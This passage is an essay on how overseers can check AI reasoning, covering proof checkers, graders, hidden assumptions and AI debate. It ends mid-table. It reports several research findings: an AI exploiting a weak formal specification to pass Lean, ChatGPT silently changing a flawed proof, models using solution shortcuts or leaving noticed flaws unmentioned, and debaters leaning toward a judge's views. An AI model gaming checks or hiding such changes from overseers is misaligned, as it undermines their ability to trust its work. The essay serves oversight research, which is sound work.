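Jope's argument also has a limit. Wright (2012) observes in *Replies Part IV* that philosophers used to assume a valid deduction always carries the warrant for its premises over to its conclusion, but many now reject this. Someone who deduces that they are not a brain in a vat from the fact that they are at a desk has already trusted their senses about the desk. The premise may count as a reason by Jope's standards, but the deduction does not test the conclusion, because it could never have shown that they were a brain in a vat.

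### Testing a source with itself

Perception is a general case of this difficulty. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), William Alston examined the arguments that perception is reliable and concluded that all the promising ones rely on perception at some point.

The obvious argument for trusting my eyes appeals to their track record. On Monday it looked to me as if it was raining, and it was. On Tuesday it looked as if a bus was coming, and one was. After enough such cases I conclude that my eyes are nearly always right. But I know it was raining because I or somebody else looked. Alston called this epistemic circularity. I have to rely on the truth of the conclusion to get the premises, whereas in an ordinary circular argument the conclusion is one of the premises. A fortune-teller could compile an equally good record for a crystal ball by consulting the ball a second time to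 check each answer.

*Reliabilism Leveled* (Jonathan Vogel, 2000) describes a driver who checks whether her petrol gauge is accurate by reading it. When it shows a full tank, she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as another success for the gauge. The gauge passes this check every time, however much petrol is in the tank.

Perception is easier to test than her gauge because our senses can disagree. A straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight. Two lines in a drawing look unequal, but a ruler shows that they are the same length. In both cases, people use perception to find a mistake in perception. Alston's argument rules out an independent demonstration that perception as a whole is reliable, but people can still discover particular errors and perhaps, if they are as unlucky as George, lose their general trust in their senses.

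An overseer can usually compare an instrument or AI grader with something independent of it. For example, an overseer can run the grader in the safety assessment on transcripts that people have labelled by hand. Those people may be wrong too, but they can at least disagree with the grader. If the only labels come from the grader, the overseer, like the driver, has nothing independent to check it against.

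### When the parties don't share a standard

A comparison settles a dispute only between people who accept the same standard. In the early seventeenth century, Galileo defended the view that the earth goes round the sun by citing what he had seen through his telescope, and Cardinal Bellarmine rejected it by citing Scripture. They disagreed about astronomy and also about what counted as evidence in astronomy. Philosophers call this a deep disagreement.

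Carter (2017), in *Epistemic Pluralism, Epistemic Relativism and ‘Hinge’ Epistemology*, asks whether the view that rational evaluation is always local leads to relativism. If all evaluation relies on hinges, two people with fundamentally different hinges could hold opposite views with equal justification, and neither could rationally persuade the other. It is then easy to conclude that neither set of standards is more correct.

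Pritchard's response draws on Donald Davidson's argument that to understand what someone says, you have to assume that most of their beliefs are ones you would consider true. So people who understand each other well enough to disagree must share many beliefs, and they can start from those.

Carter objects that the shared ground might not help, because it has to be neutral between the two sides and still favour one of them. Everyone can accept the rule "Infer A from A", but it settles nothing about the planets. A rule that telescopes outrank Scripture in astronomy would settle the question, but Bellarmine would hardly have accepted it as common ground. Carter doubts that the über hinge does any better. Both men were presumably convinced that they were not radically in error, so that conviction favours neither side. Adapting an objection that Wright makes to Coliva, Carter also argues that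 if sharing certain hinges were part of what rational assessment is, the relativist's worry should seem unintelligible to us, and it doesn't.

Gariazzo's paper is helpful on when shared ground does work. Pritchard thinks people can resolve deep disagreements "side-on", by changing someone's ordinary beliefs until a hinge changes with them. Gariazzo works out what would have to be true for this to happen to Bellarmine:

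- Bellarmine takes the Bible to be evidence about where the heavenly bodies are.
- He also accepts a principle for choosing between explanations, for example that the better one predicts more, and he would put this first if the two came into conflict.
- He is willing to accept the same observations as Galileo and later astronomers.
- Those observations, judged by that principle, favour Galileo.

A Bellarmine like this would have to change his mind about the Bible once enough observations came in, but one who put Scripture above predictive success would not. Gariazzo argues that two people can understand each other perfectly well without agreeing on which comes first. Davidson's argument secures agreement on everyday observations and basic logic, and it is hard to see how it could secure much more.

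Before a dispute begins, an overseer could ask each side what it would give up first if the evidence went against it. If one side can't name any result that would change its mind, more evidence probably won't end the disagreement, though the evidence may still be good. Bellarmine's refusal to approach astronomy as Galileo did would not have made the telescope inaccurate, although anyone who says so already accepts Galileo's view of telescopes.

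### Critics with different assumptions

A disagreement can be useful even if it never ends, because each side may notice something the other takes for granted. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino bases an account of scientific knowledge on this idea.

Longino starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. Suppose researchers find that exposure to a hormone is correlated with a kind of behaviour. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if they assume that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur, rather than being effects or by-products of them. The data don't supply that assumption, and scientists who make it usually don't mention it. Longino concludes that all empirical reasoning relies on assumptions that are neither self-evident nor logically true. Since people seldom notice their own assumptions, she relies on critics with other points of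 view to point them out.

Criticism does this job only in a community that meets certain conditions, and she proposes four:

- There are recognised venues for criticism.
- The community takes criticism up, which means that it responds and sometimes changes its views.
- It has public standards to which critics can appeal, and those standards are themselves open to criticism.
- Its members have "tempered equality of intellectual authority", which means roughly that expertise may affect how much weight a criticism gets, but social position should not.

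A company that invited outsiders to comment on a safety assessment and never altered a word would have a venue without any uptake.

Longino's example of success is physical anthropology and the study of primate behaviour. Since the 1970s, feminist researchers have brought new data to these fields and found new connections among known phenomena.

On Longino's account, a community that discovers one of its assumptions has to abandon it only if it conflicts with data the community accepts or with the community's other assumptions, values or goals. But the community does have to acknowledge that the assumption is contingent and "withdraw excessive confidence". In a safety assessment, this might mean replacing a flat claim that the model is safe with a conditional verdict that names the grader.

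She acknowledges that the method fails when every member of a community shares an assumption, because nobody inside will criticise it. The assumption may even gain credibility from having lasted so long in a community that is good at criticism. She suggests seeking critics from other communities, but admits that those who could help may be too far away in space or time, as Einstein was for nineteenth-century physicists studying the aether.

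Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, grants that a larger and more varied group is more likely to include someone who spots an unwarranted assumption. But she doesn't accept that what survives the group's criticism is more likely to be true, because it is only what the group agrees on, and whole scientific communities have agreed on false theories. Longino expects such mistakes to come to light in time through contact with the world, and remarks that tea leaves don't banish hunger. Freedman replies that Longino assumes this without arguing for it. Without an argument, two communities could each judge their own results superior by their own standards. Freedman therefore concludes that diversity is valuable for political reasons, because it makes science responsive to the needs of more people.

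Freedman's objection counts against treating survival as a sign of truth. It is weaker against a more modest plan, in which critics find the assumptions and somebody then tests them in another way. What she grants about the odds is enough for that plan, provided that the critics differ in relevant respects. She raises the question of which differences are relevant by asking whether a scientific community should also vary in height and weight. Her answer is based on who benefits from science and who bears its burdens. Experience of how graders fail would probably matter more for finding a blind grader, and experiments are needed to find out whether a varied panel of AI judges has any such advantage.

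### A check that needs no alternative

Critics often have a rival hypothesis, but people can learn that a set of assumptions is wrong before anyone has thought of the right one.

Suppose a judge allows only two hypotheses about a coin, that its chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.5, and considers them equally likely at the start. The coin then comes up heads 18 times in 20 tosses. Each head favours the fair coin by a factor of 0.5/0.4, and each tail favours the other one by a factor of 0.6/0.5. The odds on the fair coin are therefore

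(0.5/0.4)¹⁸ × (0.5/0.6)² ≈ 55.5 × 0.694 ≈ 38.5

which makes the judge about 97% sure that the coin is fair. But a fair coin hardly ever does this. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, only 211 contain 18 or more heads, so the probability is about 0.02%. For a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads it is far lower still, about 5 in a million. The judge has calculated correctly, but the 97% reflects only how much better 0.5 fits than 0.4.

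More data would make the judge more confident in the wrong answer. If the true chance of heads is 0.9 and the next experiment gives 90 heads in 100 tosses, a judge who starts again from even odds will end with odds of about 85 million to one that the coin is fair. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data on that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the judge had given a 0.9 chance of heads a prior probability of 1% and split the rest equally, the original 20 tosses would have raised that 1% to about 97%.

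In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that statisticians are often in this judge's position, because they rarely think any model they use is exactly true. They regard updating as something that happens inside a model, and recommend checking the whole model afterwards. One way is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see how often the simulations are as extreme as the real data. The judge's fitted model, a mixture of about 97% fair coin and 3% the other, would produce 18 or more heads in about 0.02% of simulations. That is a strong reason to think something in the model is wrong, even for a judge who has never considered 0.9.

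The check doesn't identify the fault. The coin may be biased, the person tossing it may be able to control how it lands, or whoever kept the record may have left out some tails.

Before running such a check, the judge also has to choose a feature of the data, such as the number of heads, and decide how rare is too rare. Improbability alone can't be the test, because any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a chance of less than one in a million with a fair coin. Suppose the coin came up heads ten times in a row and then tails ten times in a row. The number of heads would look normal, since ten is the most likely number for a fair coin. But the sequence switches between heads and tails only once, while a fair coin averages 9.5 switches and gives one or none about 0.004% of the time. A judge who counts only heads is assuming that the tosses are independent, and a judge who thinks to count the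 switches can test that assumption.

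## What does a check of the written steps establish?

Most checks of reasoning begin with someone reading the steps. In mathematics, a computer can now check the steps with very few mistakes, so mathematics is a good place to see what an accurate check establishes.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows by Lean's rules. Until recently, few proofs were checked this way because writing them out took so long. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had written a Lean proof of Fermat's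 Last Theorem in 11 days.

A proof that Lean accepts establishes its formal statement "relative to the axioms and assumptions used" (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). The result is conditional, and the list of its formal premises is complete. If a proof needs a premise that nobody has stated, Lean rejects it until someone adds the premise as an axiom or as a hypothesis of the theorem. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, describes a tool that rejects any proof with axioms outside a permitted list. Its example list has only three axioms, including the axiom of choice. A reader of the safety assessment had no comparable way to find out what it relied on.

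Users also rely on the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) reports that a bug let it accept a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture in July 2026, and that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. Running the check can also take a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat describes running out of memory almost at once. The check went through only after Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores.

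### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An example on Xena translates this into Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The translated claim is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error is easy to miss, and Lean accepts the line because it is a well-formed statement.

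People would discover this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. Suppose the Lean version covered only exponents divisible by 4. Fermat had an argument for that case in the seventeenth century, and Lean would certify it just as it would certify a proof of the whole theorem.

An AI system looking for an easy way to succeed could exploit such a gap. Reservoir gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by filling in a blank X and proving that the hypothesis is true if and only if X is. The challenger wants "true" or "false" for X, but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The instructions therefore require another check of such solutions, possibly by a person. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the general problem "specification risk"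 and leave it to humans.

The difficulty of the human part depends on the theorem. Any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake about Fermat in a few seconds. But stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, in Lean took more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, according to Xena. The same post examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of them came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

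### A correct theorem with a wrong written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the check may not cover the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example using the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof of this based on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the false claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this factorisation gives −1, but p(0) is 1, and the first factor is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a proof that Lean accepted.

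A theorem can be true and its Lean proof correct even though the written proof is wrong. The same can happen within a longer argument. *FaithSieve (2026)*, a work on grading mathematical proofs, points out that if a written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't verify either step.

Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. For example, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They argue that Lean confirms the theorem but people still have to referee the paper's intermediate results. They don't claim that the paper's bound is wrong.

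An overseer who needs only the theorem can ignore the written proof. But one who plans to reuse the proof's intermediate results, or who takes the written argument as evidence of how the AI reasons, needs a separate check that the two versions match.

### What a formal check found in a famous proof

Group theory studies symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups. Its original proof, by around 100 mathematicians, runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

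Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses. Readers tend to fill in an unstated premise like a dropped hypothesis without noticing, but Lean can't fill it in for them. Axiom also counted 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) notes that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin et al.) proves it by another route.

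The check found real gaps in the published record, but it couldn't confirm that the Lean statement describes the right list of groups. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and the mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The post argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem.

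That evidence is good against definitions that wrongly leave groups off the list. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a bad definition had left off the largest sporadic group, the statement would be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true and provable, only weaker than mathematicians think. People still have to read the definitions to rule that out.

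### What Gödel's theorem says about checking axioms

The check doesn't cover the axioms either. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it can do a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. The theorem doesn't show that nobody can ever check the axioms.

A different system may be able to prove the first system's consistency. If the first system is T, adding the axiom "T is consistent" produces a second system that proves T's consistency in one line, although the second system can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. As with the shopkeeper's scale and weight, another check may cover what the first one misses.

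A one-line proof of that kind wouldn't persuade anyone who doubted T. Longer consistency proofs also rest on assumptions. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof checker that Claude models wrote under close human supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The consistency proof assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. People who accept that set theory therefore have a strong reason to trust the checker's algorithm, but the proof gives no reason to stop doubting the set theory itself.

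A system's inability to prove its own consistency doesn't count against it either. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, so such a proof would not show that the system is consistent.

Axioms can still fail a test, because a single contradiction refutes them. Bertrand Russell found one in 1901 by considering the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, and mathematicians rebuilt the foundations of their subject in response. No one has found a contradiction in the axioms they use now, despite more than a century of heavy use, which is a good reason to rely on them but doesn't prove that they are consistent.

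### How much better step checking can help

For most arguments outside mathematics, the background commitments are much less secure than the axioms of set theory. A short calculation shows how this limits the value of checking steps. Let B be the claim that all of an argument's background commitments hold, and let C be the claim that its conclusion is true. Then

P(C) = P(C | B) P(B) + P(C | not-B) P(not-B)

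where P(C | B) is the probability of C if B holds. Suppose the argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and count C as false if B holds but any step fails. Then P(C | B) is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. Suppose also that B has a probability of 0.7, and that when B is false the conclusion still has a 0.2 chance of being true by luck. This gives

P(C) ≈ 0.818 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.63

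If the overseer checks the steps so well that each is 99.9% reliable, P(C | B) rises to about 0.98 and P(C) to about 0.75. If every step were certain, P(C) would be 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76, so further work on the steps cannot raise P(C) above 0.76 while P(B) stays at 0.7.

A value of 0.7 for P(B) isn't especially pessimistic. If the safety assessment's three conditions, on the tests, the model and the grader, were independent and each 89% likely to be true, the chance that all three hold would be about 70%.

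Suppose the overseer leaves each step 99% likely to be correct but finds out whether B is true. If B is true, they accept the conclusion and are right 81.8% of the time. If B is false, they reject the conclusion and are right 80% of the time. Overall they are right about 81% of the time, compared with 76% for an overseer who makes every step certain but always accepts the conclusion without examining B. An overseer who finds out whether B is true and also raises each step to 99.9% is right about 93% of the time.

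This ranking depends on the numbers. If P(B) were 0.99, learning whether B held would hardly help, while making the steps certain would raise P(C) from 0.81 to 0.99. Pure mathematics is roughly in this position once people have agreed on the statement, which is why formal checking is so valuable there. The calculation also slightly overstates the effect of a failed step, since a conclusion can still hold when a step fails, as the Unbalanced Group Theorem did.

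### A step checker on scientific problems

Most scientific reasoning isn't written in Lean, so people or models have to check the steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of solution that can have correct steps and a correct answer but still bypass the reasoning the problem is meant to test.

In one problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and calculated that its metal content was 81%. The calculation and the answer are both correct. But the argument also assumes that no other salt fits, and the model never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). A reader who checks the written steps one at a time will find no errors in them.

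Ren and colleagues call such shortcuts solution hacking. Using a panel of AI judges, they estimated that 8% to 44% of correct answers to hard problems relied on shortcuts, depending on the model. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

They then tried an ordinary step checker on 226 solutions with correct answers, 109 with a shortcut and 117 without. It passed 14.7% of the shortcut solutions and flagged 53% of the others, mostly because of small slips. They put its precision, the share of flagged solutions that used a shortcut, at about 42%. But those two rates imply a precision of about 60% on this sample, and would give 42% only if roughly three in ten solutions used a shortcut.

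A flag from this checker is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the checker was only about 1.6 times as likely to flag a shortcut as an honest solution. A pass is more informative, since it cuts the odds of a shortcut to about a third. But an overseer who rejected every flagged solution would throw out half the honest ones, and one who ignored minor slips to avoid this might let more shortcuts through.

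Some shortcuts are not a problem for an overseer. In another example, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It estimated their size and searched nearby numbers until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because the problem was supposed to test number theory. But anyone can confirm the answer by checking that the six numbers are prime and multiplying them, whereas confirming the thallium answer required considering the rival salts.

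A checker may also have to redo work that a solution only reports having done. In one case, a model said it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime, and the AI judge believed it. A human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867. The overseer of the safety assessment faces the same difficulty if the AI writes "I validated the grader". That sentence makes the assessment look more complete, but the claim is unverified until someone sees the results.

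### Finding the right flaw

A checker can also reject a bad solution because of a harmless slip. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, has five sets of long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked its flaws, so researchers can catch such cases by comparing the flaw a checker names with the one an expert found. On some of the tasks, the experts outperformed the best models that Recchia and colleagues tested.

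The collection concentrates on errors serious enough to produce a wrong final answer. That suits research on whether judges can find a known mistake, but it leaves out arguments like the one about thallium, where the answer is right but a premise is missing. It also requires experts who know the answer, and for a safety assessment, nobody may know whether the conclusion is right until people have used the model for some time.

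### Do models object to a bad premise?

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether capable models notice a bad premise on their own, as an overseer might hope, by giving them deliberately flawed mathematics problems. In one, a library has 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but another sentence says that 20% are in German. A model that ignores the conflict can answer that there are 20 Spanish books if it uses 10%, or 15 if it uses 20%.

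Their benchmark, PCBench, has 1,200 such problems in equal numbers of four types:

- A new premise contradicts one already in the problem, as with the library.
- A new statement contradicts something that follows from several premises together.
- A partial solution contains a mistake, and the model has to continue from it.
- A full solution contains a mistake, and the model has to answer a related question that doesn't concern it.

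Each problem came in a correct version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. Without the instruction, the 15 models identified between 4% and 40.5% of the flaws in their answers. With it, they identified between 53.5% and 77.9%. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 4% to 74.2%. The models identified direct contradictions more easily than mistakes in a procedure, and models that reasoned at length weren't consistently better than the others. Some models identified the inconsistency while reasoning but left it out of their answer.

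All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The large effect of the instruction is more likely to remain useful, because it suggests that a model may be silent about a premise only because nobody asked about it. Asking takes one sentence, so an overseer should do it every time. But PCBench doesn't count false alarms, so the results don't show how often the same instruction makes a model object to a sound premise.

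PCBench also tests something easier than finding the commitments behind a safety assessment. In all four types, the problem itself contains enough information to reveal the flaw. A model can find the flaw in the library example by comparing two sentences. But a blind grader doesn't contradict anything in the safety assessment, so a model could score 100% on PCBench and still never mention the grader.

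### Asking a model what it assumed

An overseer can ask the model to list the premises that the text leaves out. Programmers need such lists because software requests rarely cover every detail. A request for a login system may not specify how to store passwords, so the AI has to choose a method. If it chooses MD5, which is outdated, the system will pass every test of whether people can log in, but the passwords will be badly protected.

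In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) counts something as an implicit assumption of a program if it is absent from the request, the program behaves as though it holds, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but changed the program's behavior. Wu's benchmark contains 676 such assumptions across 180 pieces of AI-written code, with about 3.8 per task on average and at least two in every task.

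AssumptionMiner gives the model the request and the finished code, and asks for the assumptions in two stages. The model first lists every design decision that the request didn't require and names a realistic alternative to each. It then turns the list into structured records, which the system links to the relevant lines of code. A programmer who disagrees with a decision can change it, and the system rewrites only the parts that depend on it.

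Wu scored the lists by F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of known assumptions that appear on the list. A perfect score is 1. The best combination of openly available models reached 0.816. When Wu also required each description to name the same decision as the reference list, the best score was only 0.66. So models often correctly reported that they had made a choice about, say, handling errors, but described a different choice from the one on the reference list. If nobody noticed an assumption when compiling the reference list, missing it doesn't lower a model's score.

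The request for alternatives is probably the most useful part for an overseer to borrow. If the overseer asks "What are you assuming?", the AI may offer general caveats, such as that the data are accurate. If the overseer asks "What else could explain 10,000 clean episodes?", the AI might answer that the grader can't recognise some kinds of harm, which the overseer can test. A programmer can run the code to see what it does with passwords, but testing the grader takes examples of harm from another source.

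Lists also tend to be incomplete. In *HiddenLens*, Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026) built a system that looks for hidden assumptions in software requirements, such as what "quickly" means in "the system shall process user requests quickly". They annotated 847 hidden assumptions in 312 requirements. In their human evaluation, the system had a recall of 0.78, so it missed about one assumption in five. If an argument has four background commitments and a model has an independent 78% chance of listing each, it will list all four only about 37% of the time, and the overseer won't be able to tell from the list whether it is complete.

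HiddenLens also requires a human analyst to confirm or edit each clarification before the system rewrites a requirement. This can remove bad suggestions, but an analyst who only reviews the list may not think of what is missing from it. An overseer who writes their own list before reading the model's can compare the two and find what either one left out.

A request can also change how a model reasons, if it comes early enough. Ren and colleagues told models to state their plan before solving a problem, to mark each key step as derived or guessed, and to say so if they couldn't solve it rigorously. The share of solutions that their judges flagged as shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. Accuracy also fell, from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

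Some of the remaining shortcuts may have been better hidden, since the judges had missed 39% of the ones that experts identified. But the many refusals suggest that the models often gave up an unsupported answer when they were allowed to. An overseer who asks for assumptions should therefore accept "I can't support this step" as a reply. Even then, the model's list of assumptions may omit dispositions that it can't put into words.

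## Can debate make a judge question an assumption they already hold?

A model has little to gain by listing the assumption that would undermine its own argument, but in a debate the opposing model gains by finding it. A debater can also lose because the judge believes something false, so it sometimes has a reason to correct the judge.

### Why an opponent would look for assumptions

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is winning until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks.

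When Bob first said "Bali", the judge assumed, probably without thinking about it, that they could travel there. Alice raised this assumption because Bob's answer depended on it and hers didn't. Bob then challenged Alice's assumption that the ordinary passport service was the only one.

A debater only has to refute one thing that the other side's case depends on, however many good points the other side has made. The debate also continues after the judge feels sure, and ends only when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped the debate when Bali seemed obviously right would not have heard about the passport.

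Suppose one AI defends the safety assessment's conclusion, that the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000, and another attacks it. Since the arithmetic is correct, the attacker would do better to ask whether anyone has tested the grader on known examples of harm. If the defender has no answer, the judge can at least make the verdict explicitly conditional on the grader's reliability. Longino relies on critics with different points of view to notice such assumptions, while debate tries to get the same criticism by rewarding it.

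### When nobody gains by raising it

In many experiments the two debaters are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues recommend this because a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent couldn't refute. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both parts. But copies of a model probably share many blind spots. A debater can attack an assumption it accepts, but only if it thinks of the attack. If training has left a model with no tendency to doubt graders, doubting them may not occur to either copy. *TRACE* (2026), a scheme for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, therefore includes "epistemic diversity" among the conditions that give a debate evaluative force.

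An assumption can also go unchallenged because its failure would help neither side. If two nineteenth-century physicists had debated whether the earth drags the aether along with it, neither would have won by saying that there was no aether. Similarly, if two AIs debate which of two models is safer, and the same grader scored both models, a grader that misses unsafe behavior undermines both cases. Irving and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to instruct the judge to reward a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be answered. Many later experiments assign each debater an answer to defend, so neither is assigned to argue that the question can't be answered.

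Sometimes a debater thinks of the right attack but expects the judge to reject it. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Belief bias is psychologists' term for judging an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Suppose a judge who trusts automated graders has a 0.2 probability of accepting an attack on the grader and a 0.6 probability of accepting a complaint about repeated test templates. A debater trying to win will talk about the templates, even if the grader is the real problem.

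Some evidence suggests that models adapt to the judge in this way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, put moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion to four models, and kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed the same when they reworded the question. They then described to each model a judge whose character conflicted with its view. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a judge inclined to vigilante justice. When asked which side they would prefer to argue, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own.

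Yet the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The paper takes this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge in the actual debates was instructed to be objective and didn't play the character, so the experiment doesn't show whether flattering the judge would have helped a debater win. It also can't show whether anyone reached a wrong answer, since the questions had no agreed answers. But it suggests that a debater who knows the judge's assumptions may build on them rather than question them.

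The rules of a debate can exclude evidence that would correct a judge. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which digit a hidden image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, which was an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% when the pixels were random. The lies that still fooled the judge were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't refute a false 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

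### A test with mistaken beliefs about science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate helps judges who start with a false belief. They analysed the answers of 507 people on ten science and technology topics, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft.

Each topic had a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the general question was whether people have ever built planes that can fly at or above the speed of sound. In one of the specific pairs, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up because supersonic travel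 wasn't viable. Someone who thinks such planes never existed will probably find the false statement more natural.

Participants first chose between the general statements, which sorted them into judges whose general belief was right and judges whose general belief was wrong. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements. Others had a consultancy session with a single copy, which defended a statement the researchers assigned to it. Finally, everyone answered the specific question again. Each person saw only one session, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier debate.

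Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. More people had started wrong than right, so random switching would also have raised accuracy, but only about 13 or 14 of those 23 people would have switched to the right answer.

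Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Among the 80 people who heard from a single adviser, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, while accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started with lower accuracy, though, and the two groups' final accuracies differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The case for debate over consultancy therefore depends on how people's answers changed.

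Among the 45 people in the debate group who had a wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. This result bears most closely on mistaken assumptions, but it wasn't statistically significant on its own, and more than half of these people still chose the false statement afterwards.

The result also doesn't show that they gave up the general belief, because the researchers measured it only before the debate. People don't always make their beliefs fit together, even though anyone who accepts that a ban hurt an existing market for supersonic flights should, in principle, also accept that supersonic planes existed. Across the human experiments, only about two-thirds of the initial specific answers agreed with the person's general belief.

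Carro and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by asking another 89 people about a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed someone's general belief, that change should have helped them answer the new question too. Accuracy was 50.6% on the debated question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

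The paper nevertheless suggests that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% that people reached on the debated question itself. But the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the similarity is weak evidence. The figure for people with a wrong general belief rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, which is encouraging but could be chance.

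### Model judges given a false belief

The same experiment was harder to run with AI judges because they already knew most of the facts, so the researchers wrote a general belief, true or false, into each judge's instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the judge read the debate.

| Judge | Wrong belief: before | Wrong belief: after | Right belief: before | Right belief: after |
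|---|---|---|---|---|
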